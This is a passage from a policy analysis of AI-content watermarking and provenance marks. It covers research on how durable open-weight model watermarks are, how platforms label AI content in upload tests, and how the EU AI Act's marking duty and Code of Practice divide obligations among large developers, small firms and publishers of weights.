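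The merging test is harsher than most real merges. People usually combine models from the same family, and if the developer released only a marked version, all of those models would descend from it. But many developers have already published unmarked weights, which will remain available for merging or for use on their own even if a rule requires marks in later models.

Distilling on more text seems to make the watermark last longer. In an experiment on the much smaller GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues raised the amount from about 40 million tokens to about nine billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths, the detector found 91% of marked passages instead of 66%. The gain was smaller on web text, from 73% to 84%. Using 225 times as much text would be expensive for a large model, and a company with its own data centres could afford it more easily than a start-up.

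### OpenMark and later methods

Xue and colleagues propose OpenMark, the most direct attempt to improve on these results. Earlier methods make the student model copy a fixed pattern, whereas OpenMark trains the pattern and the model together, so the pattern can shift towards one that is easier for the model to learn. During training, OpenMark also estimates which change to the weights would do most to erase the watermark, and makes the model less sensitive to that change.

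Xue and colleagues compared it with three earlier methods on Llama 3 8B. The detection rates below again allow 5% false positives.

| Change to the model | Best earlier method | OpenMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 34% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 300 steps | 48% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 1,500 steps | 23% | 37% |
| Fine-tuning on code, 1,500 steps | 30% | 39% |

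OpenMark beats the earlier methods throughout, but it still loses most of its marks to prolonged fine-tuning.

OpenMark modestly reduces the quality of a model's output. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and lower is usually better. It rose from 3.6 for the original model to 4.2 with OpenMark, compared with 4.9 or more for the earlier methods. Accuracy on four standard tests fell by at most 0.43 percentage points. When the model worked as an agent that answers questions in several steps, accuracy fell by 8.4% relative to the unmarked model, a drop that might well concern a developer selling an agent.

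When few documents are marked, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even at the rates OpenMark's unaltered model reached, 92% detection with 1% false positives. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, imagine a platform that screens a million documents, of which a thousand are marked. At OpenMark's rates, the platform would correctly flag 920 documents and wrongly flag 9,990. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths, detection at the same cut-off drops to 17%, so it would correctly flag only 170 and still wrongly flag 9,990. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the marked text.

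OpenMark also does not solve the problem of private detectors. The developer keeps the detector and the unmarked original secret, so outsiders would still depend on the developer to check a text.

Watermarks have proved easier to protect against merging than against fine-tuning. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly blended the model with its unmarked original during training, and trained it so that the blend still produced the watermark. With one common merging technique, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points, and by up to 51, at a 1% false-positive rate. Before merging, the model was no worse than one with an ordinary distilled watermark.

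Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the new training, and to 28–40% on other subjects. Merging two fine-tuned versions of the watermarked model brought detection back above the level of either one, which is encouraging because people often merge models this way.

This training was also cheap enough for a small developer. It took eight graphics processors about six hours, or 48 processor-hours, compared with 16 for ordinary distillation. At a hypothetical $3 per processor-hour, that is $144 instead of $48. Training a larger model would cost more.

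### Signing keys on users' computers

Content Credentials have a similar problem, because a developer that puts its signing key inside downloadable software gives every user a copy. Encrypting the key only slows down people trying to extract it, because the software has to be able to use the key, and the user controls the computer it runs on.

A credential can't be trusted if thousands of strangers hold its signing key, because any of them could extract the key and sign any file in the product's name. The certificate authority would then have to revoke the certificate, which would also hurt honest users, as it did Nikon's photographers.

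A developer could give each installation its own key, which would limit the damage if one were stolen. But the owner of the installation could still use that key to sign false records.

The software could instead send each picture to the developer's server for signing. This would keep the key safe, but the developer couldn't easily tell whether the model had made the picture or the user had supplied it. It also wouldn't suit people who run models at home because they want privacy or have no reliable internet connection.

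The special hardware behind C2PA's Level 2 would stop users from copying the key, but an altered program could still use the hardware to sign something false. To prevent that, the hardware would have to sign only for unaltered software, which fits badly with open weights, since they are released so that people can change them. Casper and colleagues discuss tying whole models to secure hardware and conclude that it might suit a few niche uses but could be too expensive for developers with fewer resources.

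Public-key watermarks have the same weakness, since a downloaded generator would have to contain the secret key.

None of this affects a company that runs an open-weight model on its own server. It can keep the key there and apply for a certificate like any other hosted service.

### What a robustness standard would do to competition

The effect on competition depends on how robust regulators and platforms require watermarks to be. EU law requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible, with an exception for some local deployment, but a standard could be much stricter or more lenient.

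A strict standard might require a developer to show that its watermark survives the changes people commonly make, including fine-tuning. No method tested so far would pass. Open-weight developers would have to stop publishing weights or leave the market, and sellers of hosted models would lose some of their cheapest competition. Part of the hosted sellers' advantage would reflect a real difference, since their watermarks last longer. But the rule would also take open models away from customers who preferred them for price or privacy.

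Watermarking rules wouldn't hurt every small developer. A five-person company with a hosted image generator could add Pixel Seal for free, and its watermarks would pass most tests of ordinary handling. If it had fine-tuned an open-weight model, the training might have erased the original watermark, but the company could add a new one to each picture it generated. The developers at risk are those that distribute weights, and they include Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as volunteers.

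Google would lose little by withdrawing an open model, because it also sells hosted ones. The small companies that build on open models would lose more, because they would have to train their own, which few can afford, or rent one from a large developer. This is the most plausible way for a strict standard to entrench incumbents.

The choice of tests could also favour particular watermarks. A standard that tested for heavy cropping would rule out TrustMark, while Pixel Seal would probably pass. This would matter little to small developers, since both are free. They would be worse off if the pass mark were so high that only SynthID could reach it, because Google decides who may use SynthID on images.

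A strict standard is harder to justify for text, because if marks had to survive paraphrasing, the largest hosted models would probably fail too. A regulator that required open models' marks to survive fine-tuning, but didn't require hosted models' marks to survive paraphrasing, would need to justify the difference. It could argue that paraphrasing removes the mark from one text, while a single fine-tuned model can produce any number of unmarked texts. That argument is fair, but older unmarked models can do the same, so the rule would achieve little while they remained available.

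A lenient standard might only require developers to release their models with a working mark, whatever users did afterwards. Open-weight developers could meet it at modest cost, judging by the training times that Scharff and colleagues report. Many altered copies would then produce text with a faint mark or none, so readers could conclude even less from a missing mark. Customers who dislike watermarks could switch to those copies, which would help open-weight developers and hurt hosted ones. Platforms might respond by recognising only the marks of a few hosted services, which would disadvantage open-weight developers who had followed the rules.

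Regulators could also make developers and hosts each responsible for what they control. The developer of an open-weight model would build in the best mark it reasonably could, and any company that hosted the model would add its own mark during generation. Small hosts could do this with free tools, and nobody would have to guarantee that a mark would survive changes made by others. People who run altered models on their own computers could still produce unmarked content.

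## Whether platforms read and show the marks

Certificates and watermarks affect competition only when someone treats marked and unmarked content differently. The large social networks now sometimes do this, mainly by labelling content they recognise as AI-made.

### What happens on upload

When someone posts the AI picture of the flooded street, the platform can start by reading the file's metadata, which may contain a Content Credential or a simpler field defined by the IPTC. A generator can use the IPTC field to label the picture as made by an algorithm, without a signature or certificate. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, names nine platforms that say they look for signals attached when content was made, including Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube.

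Platforms disclose little about which marks they read. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published rules of four platforms in August 2026. TikTok and YouTube say they detect C2PA metadata, Instagram refers to industry-standard signals, and X names no method. None of the four mentions C2PA's trust list or a competitor's watermark.

Platforms may not need a signature to label a picture. In an upload test that Rijsbosch and colleagues ran in September, TikTok labelled a picture from Meta AI that carried only unsigned metadata. That is only one picture, but if platforms generally accept unsigned metadata, a five-person company can get its output labelled without going through C2PA's conformance programme.

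AI labels may be easy to miss. TikTok and X put all of theirs where users could see them directly, but about 40% of Instagram's and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description.

Platforms also tend to discard the metadata. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files again, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find. TikTok consistently added a new signed record of its own label, but the other platforms mostly didn't. Saving a picture from one network and posting it on another will therefore often remove the mark that small developers can add most easily, while a SynthID watermark may survive.

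Finally, the platform decides how widely to show the post. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) states that a label alone doesn't change how a video is recommended or whether it can earn money. EU guidance links labelling to stronger measures such as demotion and removal, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), and Instagram uses both. Of the moderation decisions Instagram reported to an EU database between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31% concerned synthetic media, and nearly all of those removed or demoted the content. But the figures don't show whether a mark, or a missing one, affected those decisions.

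### The upload tests

The early results were poor. In a test published in October 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, put up 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test from the same month, in which journalists uploaded a single signed video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see, and all eight stripped the Content Credential.

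Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a repeat of an earlier test in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the latest test in September, seven weeks after the EU's marking duty began. They asked ten popular tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down the street, posted the 17 resulting files from an empty account and looked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

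| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram's improvement is too large to be chance. However, the two tests used different tools, and six of Instagram's 14 labels in September seem to have appeared only in the description. The changes at TikTok and YouTube are less certain because a few files could account for them.

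Platforms label content from ordinary users less often than these test files. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 real posts by hand and found 43 realistic deepfakes under search terms such as "war" and "police". Only 14 of the 43 had a platform's label. Some users had probably removed the marks before posting, and others may have used generators that don't add any.

Platforms have added more labels since then. YouTube began labeling AI-generated music in October, according to *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026). In November, X showed advertisers a new automated label that would explain how a post used AI and why X had flagged it. Hutchinson expects the label to help creators contest mistakes (*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). Nobody has yet published a comparable upload test of either change.

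The September results can also be counted by tool, which gives a rough idea of whether platforms recognise large developers' marks more often.

| Tool | Machine-readable marks | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | C2PA, SynthID | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | C2PA | 6 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | Other metadata | 3 of 4 |
| CapCut | C2PA | 5 of 7 |
| Meta AI | Other metadata | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | C2PA, SynthID | 2 of 3 |
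| OpenAI | C2PA, with SynthID on the image | 4 of 7 |
| Adobe | C2PA | 4 of 7 |
| Luma | None | 2 of 7 |
| Kling | Other metadata | 1 of 7 |

Runway is far smaller than OpenAI or Adobe, but platforms labelled its one picture about as often as their files. Although OpenAI and Adobe both sit on C2PA's steering committee, platforms failed to label three of the seven uploads from each. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that platforms ignore small developers' marks. Files without a machine-readable mark can also be labelled. Luma's had only a visible logo, and two platforms each labelled one of them.

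All ten tools are commercial services, so the test says nothing about pictures from an open-weight model on somebody's own computer.

### How many generators mark their output

The best evidence on open models is a count from before the EU duty. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) made at least two pictures with each of 50 widely used image generators. They searched the pictures for metadata and known watermarks, and read the developers' documentation and any available code. Nineteen systems, or 38%, marked at least some of their output.

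| Type of system | Systems that marked output |
|---|---|
| Developers that run their own models | 8 of 10 |
| Apps that use a named model from another developer | 6 of 15 |
| Models and apps hosted on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| Apps that don't disclose their model | 3 of 15 |

The true figure could be somewhat higher, because a developer might use a watermark that no public tool can detect. But the marking could hardly be much more robust, since many of the 19 relied on metadata alone.

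Marking was most common among large, well-funded companies, but the table doesn't show a simple split between open and closed models. Whether images were marked depended on the company running the model. Stability AI marked images made on its own website, while its open-weight SDXL model produced unmarked ones on Hugging Face. Mistral's chatbot used an image model from Black Forest Labs, and Mistral added the C2PA metadata itself.

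Rijsbosch and colleagues worried that the legal burden would fall mostly on small app makers, even though a few large developers could build marks into the models that those apps use. There are signs that large developers are starting to do so. In October 2025, OpenAI's version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor a Content Credential, but a Sora video made through OpenAI's developer site in September 2026 had a credential.

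The September test is also the closest thing to a newer count of how many tools mark their output. Nine of the ten tools added a machine-readable mark, and 15 of the 17 files had one. The difference from the earlier 38% doesn't show that the law transformed the market, because the newer test covered only popular commercial tools, and eight of the ten developers running their own models were already marking in 2025. The test also took place during a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. Repeating the 50-system count would show whether the small apps and Hugging Face systems, most of which marked nothing, have since started marking.

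### Companies that generate and distribute

Four of the ten tools belong to companies that also own one of the tested platforms: Meta AI and Instagram, CapCut and TikTok, Grok and X, and Gemini and YouTube. Each platform labelled every file from its own company's tool, six out of six. They labelled 30 of the other 53 uploads.

YouTube lets creators remove a label that its detection system has added by mistake, but not if they used YouTube's own AI tools or if the file has C2PA metadata showing that it is entirely AI-made. A creator who wants to avoid the label therefore has a reason to choose a generator that adds no metadata over one from Google. If anything, the rule disadvantages developers that mark their output, including Google.

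Google has more ways to favour its own marks than any other company in the test. It could rank content higher when it recognises SynthID, or check for no watermark except SynthID in its browser, search engine and phones, a route to readers that a start-up's own watermark lacks. Google has partly done the second. EBU (2026), the association of European public-service broadcasters, reports that Google has built SynthID checks into Gemini, Chrome and Search.

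Google has also added a check for Content Credentials to Gemini. The check is open to any company that can sign them. There is no good evidence that Google ranks content by whose mark it carries. InfoQ reports that Google does suggest businesses use its separate detection service for "sorting feeds". That service doesn't depend on marks, so a developer wouldn't avoid it by leaving out a mark or gain anything by adding SynthID.

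Meta could make Instagram recognise its own watermark, Content Seal, and leave competitors to rely on metadata. Instagram seemed to be doing something similar in March 2026, when, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, it appeared to read the simple IPTC field, which Meta AI uses, but not C2PA metadata, which Google and OpenAI use. By September, however, Instagram was labelling files from Google, OpenAI, Grok and Runway.

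Incompatible formats explain the March results at least as well as favouritism does. LinkedIn read C2PA metadata but missed Meta's pictures. Pinterest read OpenAI's C2PA metadata but not Google's, because the two companies used different versions of the standard. IPTC recommends that generators write both C2PA and IPTC metadata, which a small developer could do as easily as Google.

These companies don't even recognise their own marks reliably. In 2025 Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools. Vyas and Davis (2026) report in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* that the public detector Meta released in July 2026 missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta told them that the detector was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

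Companies that both build AI models and run platforms can favour their own marks, and Google has given SynthID a head start among people who choose to check a picture. On social feeds, where most people never check, the evidence points to patchy engineering rather than favouritism. This could change quickly if a platform began to reward marks it recognised, for instance by paying creators only for AI videos whose origin it could confirm.

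### What labels and missing labels do to readers

In most experiments, when only some posts carry a warning, people find the others more credible, a result known as the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. The theory that marking rules entrench incumbents assumes the opposite, that people will distrust unmarked content.

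That finding comes from warnings on disputed content, which are stronger than AI labels, but an experiment with AI labels on images, summarised in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), found a similar pattern. As intended, the labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. They also made people more receptive to false claims with unlabelled human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images.

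The last result matters most for developers. A charity that illustrates an accurate appeal with images from a generator that marks its output may lose some credibility, and it might avoid that loss by using a generator whose output platforms don't recognise.

The size of the penalty is uncertain. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment on a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article labelled as AI-generated. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. Other experiments have found no significant effect on credibility. In one experiment with Airbnb profiles, people trusted supposedly AI-written profiles less only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of AI and human writing, which is what social feeds contain.

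Findings on engagement are just as mixed. *Unspectacular Feed* cites work in which a plain AI label had little effect on whether people intended to like or share a post. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies suggesting that labels could reduce engagement, and note that this would discourage creators from disclosing their use of AI. Intentions stated in a survey are also a weak guide to how people behave.

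None of the upload tests compared the reach of the same content with and without a recognised mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues deleted their posts after a day to limit exposure. The deepfakes they found in real feeds had a median of 160,000 views, and most of those posted under the risky search terms had no label, so a missing label doesn't prevent a post from spreading. But the sample came from posts the platforms' systems had recommended, so it can't be used to estimate how many unlabelled posts those systems had demoted.

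People could still become suspicious of content that lacks proof of human origin. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that people may put too much faith in content marked as genuine. If most cameras signed their photographs, readers might doubt any picture without a camera's credential. That would hurt photographers with old cameras, but it wouldn't obviously help Google against a start-up, because neither can honestly put a camera's credential on a generated picture. The start-up would lose out only if people preferred pictures openly labelled as AI to pictures of unknown origin, and so far they seem to prefer the latter.

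## What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

A platform can ignore every mark described so far without breaking the AI Act, because the Act's marking rule, Article 50(2), applies to providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that only distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer, though the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) strongly encourage platforms to preserve marks. Separately, the Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms some reason to read the marks, because it requires them to limit systemic risks such as disinformation. Developers still have to pay for marking even if other companies don't show readers the marks.

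### The duty and its limits

Article 50(2) covers systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text. Providers must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A provider that adds a watermark nobody can check has not made the output detectable, and the guidelines treat that as a breach.

The marks and detectors must also be reliable, meaning they correctly separate the provider's AI output from other content when nobody has altered the file, and robust, meaning they still do so after common edits and deliberate attacks. They must be interoperable, so that people can detect AI content whichever technique its provider chose. They must also be effective, meaning they let people tell what the system generated, which requires results that readers can understand.

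Providers have to meet these requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under the guidelines, feasibility depends on what current technology can do for a given system, not on the provider's resources. Lacking a watermarking engineer therefore doesn't excuse a five-person company. But the state of the art excludes experimental methods, which should spare open-weight developers from having to use watermarks that fine-tuning mostly erases.

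Cost plays a fairly small role in the guidelines. Their examples involve output that would benefit little from a mark. A car's navigation system can use metadata alone if its output can't leave the car, and technical documents that stay inside a company may need no mark. Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice*, an article from the law firm Bird & Bird, concludes that "an architectural impossibility can excuse where mere expense cannot".

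That reading is hard on small firms. It may also be stricter than the law, since Article 50(2) lists cost without any such restriction. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. But national authorities are likely to follow them for now, and Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, expects them to be the authorities' primary reference.

Some output needs no mark, including spelling corrections, minor colour adjustments, translations and source code. Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, reports that OpenAI is marking code generated in the EU anyway, to comply with the new rules. A start-up that copied OpenAI could do more work than it needs to under the guidelines.

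A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the lower of the two limits applies. The maximum fine is therefore 3% of turnover both for an SME with €1 million in turnover (€30,000) and for a large firm with €10 billion (€300 million).

The limit on fines is highest, relative to turnover, for companies that have only just outgrown SME status. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is €3 million, so the €15 million limit applies, which is 15% of turnover. Authorities are supposed to consider the economic viability of these mid-sized companies when they set a fine, so the actual fine could be much lower.

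The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026) reported the end of that grace period in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Providers don't have to mark output from before August.

The grace period favoured established products. A start-up that launched an image generator on 3 August had to mark its images from launch, while generators already on the market had four more months. This advantage has now ended, so it doesn't amount to entrenchment. Small firms also had little time to prepare, because the Commission published its final guidelines on 20 July, 13 days before the duty began.

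### Open-source systems and bare models

The AI Act exempts most free and open-source AI systems, but the exemption doesn't extend to Article 50. So volunteers who release a free desktop image generator have to mark its pictures, even if they earn nothing from it.

The guidelines treat models, data and tools as components, and a provider of open-source components has no duty under Article 50 unless they amount to an AI system. Model weights alone do not, because they can't be used without software to run them and a way to enter prompts. A developer that only publishes weights can therefore leave out the marks. The Commission encourages it to build them in where this is feasible and proportionate, mainly to help companies that use the model later.

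The duty then falls on whoever turns the weights into a system and offers it in the EU under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A company that builds a system only for its own staff has the duty too. The developer of the weights can also be the system's provider. Mistral, for example, has an Article 50 duty for its chatbot but not for a bare model.

An image generator that anyone can use in a browser is plainly a system, and a weights file with a few lines of sample code probably isn't, but the guidelines don't specify how much software a developer can add before the package becomes a system. They also don't give an example of a private person assembling a generator at home from downloaded parts. The Act exempts personal use from the duties of deployers, and an authority seems very unlikely to treat people as providers because they make pictures for themselves.

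This division removes much of the threat that a strict robustness standard would pose to open-weight developers. They can keep publishing weights in the EU without proving that a mark will survive fine-tuning. The companies that build on those weights, many of them small, bear the compliance costs instead.

The EU's final code of practice encourages signatories to build marking into their models but does not require it. The second draft would have required it, while the Commission's draft guidelines only encouraged it, as Conventus Law noted in May 2026. Under the draft requirement, an open-weight developer that wanted the benefits of signing would have had to release weights with a built-in mark, although no existing method for this is durable.

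### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50(2) doesn't name a technique. Six independent experts, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, supplied the detail in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. More than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments took part in the drafting, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page of the same title.

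The code is voluntary and in principle adds no legal obligations. But a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the law. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* warns that such a provider may have to compare its measures with the code's in a "gap analysis" and answer more requests for information. Different national authorities will assess its methods individually. Authorities can reduce a signatory's fine for following the code.

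A company that signs must accept every commitment in the provider section, and signing doesn't prove that it complies with the law. A gap analysis is a nuisance for a large developer with its own legal department, but it could be so expensive for a small firm with an unusual technique that signing is the only realistic choice.

#### Two layers of marking

Under the code, images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs need both metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata records that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and the provider must sign and timestamp it. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark.

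Under the code, text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this threshold because current methods have at least "a basic level of reliability" at that length. That reliability is limited, since the 200-word text in the earlier SynthID-Text example fell well short of the detector's cut-off. They accept that short texts will be harder to detect, but the code still requires a watermark on those of at least 200 tokens.

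Signatories normally have to protect their signing keys, but the code makes an exception where the setting doesn't permit this, "for example in a local deployment scenario". The volunteers with the desktop image generator could ship a key inside the program and still follow the code, though they couldn't expect a C2PA certificate for that key. The provider section doesn't mention C2PA or require a place on any trust list, so a small developer can satisfy the code with a signature that checking tools would attribute to an unknown source.

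Signatories also have to forbid users from deliberately removing metadata marks. This would be hard to reconcile with an open-source licence, which lets people change the software as they like, so a note in the documentation is enough for open-source systems and models. The signatory isn't responsible if other people ignore the note.

#### Free detectors, with exceptions

Each mark needs a matching detector. A signatory can provide one by releasing software, running an online service, or publishing a specification that others can use to build one. If the general public may see the content, they must be able to check it free of charge.

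A provider with fewer than a million monthly users can charge heavy users of its detector a reasonable fee if the detector is expensive to run. But regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access.

For plain text, signatories can limit access to the watermark detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, as Anthropic has done. The code allows this because weak text watermarks may give misleading results, and the restriction is meant to end once better methods exist. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that most people can't use the detectors that are supposed to inform them. This seems fair, since Article 50 is intended to inform the people exposed to the content. The restriction also favours developers that already have a detector, because outsiders can't compare its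 accuracy with that of a smaller rival.

The guidelines allow private detectors only until there is a standard detector that works for every provider, preferably one that runs on the user's own device. A standard detector would weaken the control that Google and Anthropic now have over detection, but the guidelines set no date for it.

A provider can replace its detector only with one that still recognises its older marks. If the provider closes without a replacement, it has to give the detector to the authorities. Start-ups fail more often than large companies like Google, so without this requirement customers might avoid small providers for fear that their marks would become unreadable.

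#### Testing without a pass mark

Bontcheva and colleagues list the changes that marks should survive, including compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. They set no minimum detection rate. Most text watermarks would fail a literal requirement to survive paraphrasing, so providers that use them would have to rely on the qualifier "to the extent technically feasible".

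The list covers only changes to the content, not fine-tuning, merging or other changes to a model's weights. The code is therefore much closer to lenient than to strict, and an open-source provider can follow it by releasing a system whose marks work at the time of release.

Measure 4.2 of the code requires signatories to test their marks and detectors under realistic conditions, before launch and regularly afterwards. A firm that builds on another company's model or watermark can rely on that company's test results, as long as the solution meets the code's requirements. Until there are recognised benchmarks, signatories can use their own. They can also choose to bring in outside experts or test under a regulator's supervision.

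The measure's final duty is harder for a borrower to pass on. Signatories must monitor and correct well-founded problems that they find or that others report. If a customer shows a ten-person firm that its pictures are coming out unmarked, the firm can't simply rely on its supplier's old test report.

Small firms can keep their compliance records and staff training in proportion to their size, and they can reuse a supplier's documents. A firm that uses open-source marking tools only has to document what isn't already public. This relief mostly reduces paperwork. Small firms still need the two layers of marking, the detector, and the tests, so their remaining cost depends on whether they can use technology that others have built.

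### Connecting the detectors

A reader who finds a picture of unknown origin doesn't know whose detector to try, so signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. The code gives them four ways to do this, which they can combine.

One is a standard access method, which lets any checking tool send the same kind of query to every developer's detector. This would reduce reliance on Google's detector, because small developers could keep their own keys and checking tools could still reach their detectors. But it could create a lot of traffic. If a newspaper checked 10,000 pictures a day and 100 developers ran detectors, the tool would send a million queries a day. A start-up that may have made none of the pictures would receive 10,000 of those queries and couldn't charge for them.

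False alarms would also add up, as they would in a service that tests each text against many keys. If each of the 100 detectors wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures, and their errors are independent, the newspaper could wrongly suspect about 950 of 10,000 genuine photographs.

A signpost avoids most of this. It is a mark that anyone can read and that identifies the detector to use, so the newspaper would send one query for each marked picture. This option would probably help small developers most, since a start-up's signpost would work like Google's. It needs a common format and a public list that links signposts to detectors, and somebody would have to run that list fairly. Because anyone can read the signpost, an attacker could find and remove it. The watermark underneath might survive, but the newspaper would no longer know whose it was.

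Signatories can also form a consortium with a shared detector. This could help small developers or make them more dependent on a large one, depending on who runs the detector and holds the keys. To prevent abuse, the code requires that any signatory can join, including small firms, and that the detector treats members equally. A developer that hasn't signed the code would have no right to join. Google's public SynthID Detector, which covers four companies and has no published terms for joining, doesn't yet look like such a consortium.

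The last option is any other solution that works about as well. This allows better ideas, but large developers could also agree on private connections among themselves and argue that the result is comparable. How much the option helps small firms will depend on what the authorities accept.

The options would work better if signatories agreed on common formats. The code provides for a task force to help with this, and the Commission planned to launch two in September 2026, one for each section of the code. The Commission's page on the signatories, updated on 18 November, still describes them as "to be launched" and reports no meetings or results. There is little public trace of any work by the providers' task force, and the interoperability deadline is close. Large developers can choose an option by themselves and expect others to adapt, while a ten-person firm may have to wait to see which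 one its supplier picks.

### Three providers

Three hypothetical companies show how the Act divides the duties. A large developer runs its own model and sells access through an interface. A ten-person firm uses that interface in a product that writes property listings and makes pictures for them. A third company publishes only the weights of a similar model.

| Company | Must build | May borrow | Remains liable for |
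|---|---|---|---|
| Large hosted developer | Marks, free detectors, tests, records and a link to other detectors | Another company's watermark, detector and test results | The output of its own systems |
| Ten-person firm | Compliance records and any marks its supplier doesn't provide | Its supplier's marks, detector, tests and documents | Its product's output, even if a borrowed mark fails |
| Publisher of weights alone | Nothing under Article 50(2) | Any marking tool, if it chooses to add marks | Nothing under Article 50(2), unless it also offers a system |

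The table assumes that the two providers follow the code. The large developer has the most to build, but can spread the cost over all its customers. It may not need its own watermark, since OpenAI uses Google's. It can also decide how widely to mark output outside the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide. OpenAI's text watermark, by contrast, is for the EU.

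The ten-person firm first has to work out whether it is a provider. According to Conventus Law, a company that only passes prompts to a finished chatbot and shows the answers is a deployer, so the duty stays with the chatbot's developer. A company that builds its own workflow around a model, with its own purpose and data, is probably a provider. Many products fall between these two cases, and a small firm may need a lawyer to tell it whether it is a provider or a deployer.

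Suppose the property firm is a provider. Its supplier's pictures arrive with metadata and a watermark, but the firm's software drops the metadata when it resizes them. The firm has to sign new metadata or change its software. This is manageable for pictures, and the firm could also add a free watermark.

Text is harder to mark, because the firm doesn't control how the supplier's model chooses its words. Conventus Law notes that watermarking text after it has been generated is not yet an established technique. If the supplier doesn't mark the text, the firm can change suppliers, or do whatever is feasible and keep a file explaining why it couldn't do more. It may also struggle to find out whether the text is marked, as the small firms found when they asked Google about Gemini's text.

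This arrangement gives large developers a selling point. A hosted model that comes with marks, a detector and test reports saves the property firm a lot of work compared with bare weights, which include none of these. The code therefore makes renting a model more attractive without requiring it.

But the same firm could avoid this dependence by running the published weights on its own server, if it had the additional engineering skill required. It could add SynthID-Text with its own key, mark the pictures with Pixel Seal and operate its own detectors. No supplier could then change the marks without warning or refuse to confirm that they were there. If the firm fine-tuned the model heavily, it might also become the provider of a general-purpose model, which brings separate duties.

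The publisher of the weights has the lightest legal burden. It could voluntarily sign the code to help its users, but its model would then be subject to commitments that Article 50(2) doesn't impose on it, which is a reason not to sign. If it later put a public chatbot on its website, it would become a provider and need everything in the table's first row, although its smaller size might reduce the paperwork.

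### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code. The provider section had 103 signatories and the deployer section had 219, so 56 had signed both. The Commission counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and described about half of them as small and recent companies.

Several developers of open-weight models, including Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, have signed the provider section. All of them also run hosted services, so they needed to comply anyway. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Stability AI and NVIDIA have not signed, and neither has Hugging Face.

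The missing signatures prove little, because these companies may be complying in other ways, and a company that only releases weights in the EU isn't subject to the duty. Apple, Amazon and Adobe haven't signed the provider section either, so reluctance to sign isn't limited to small or open-weight developers.

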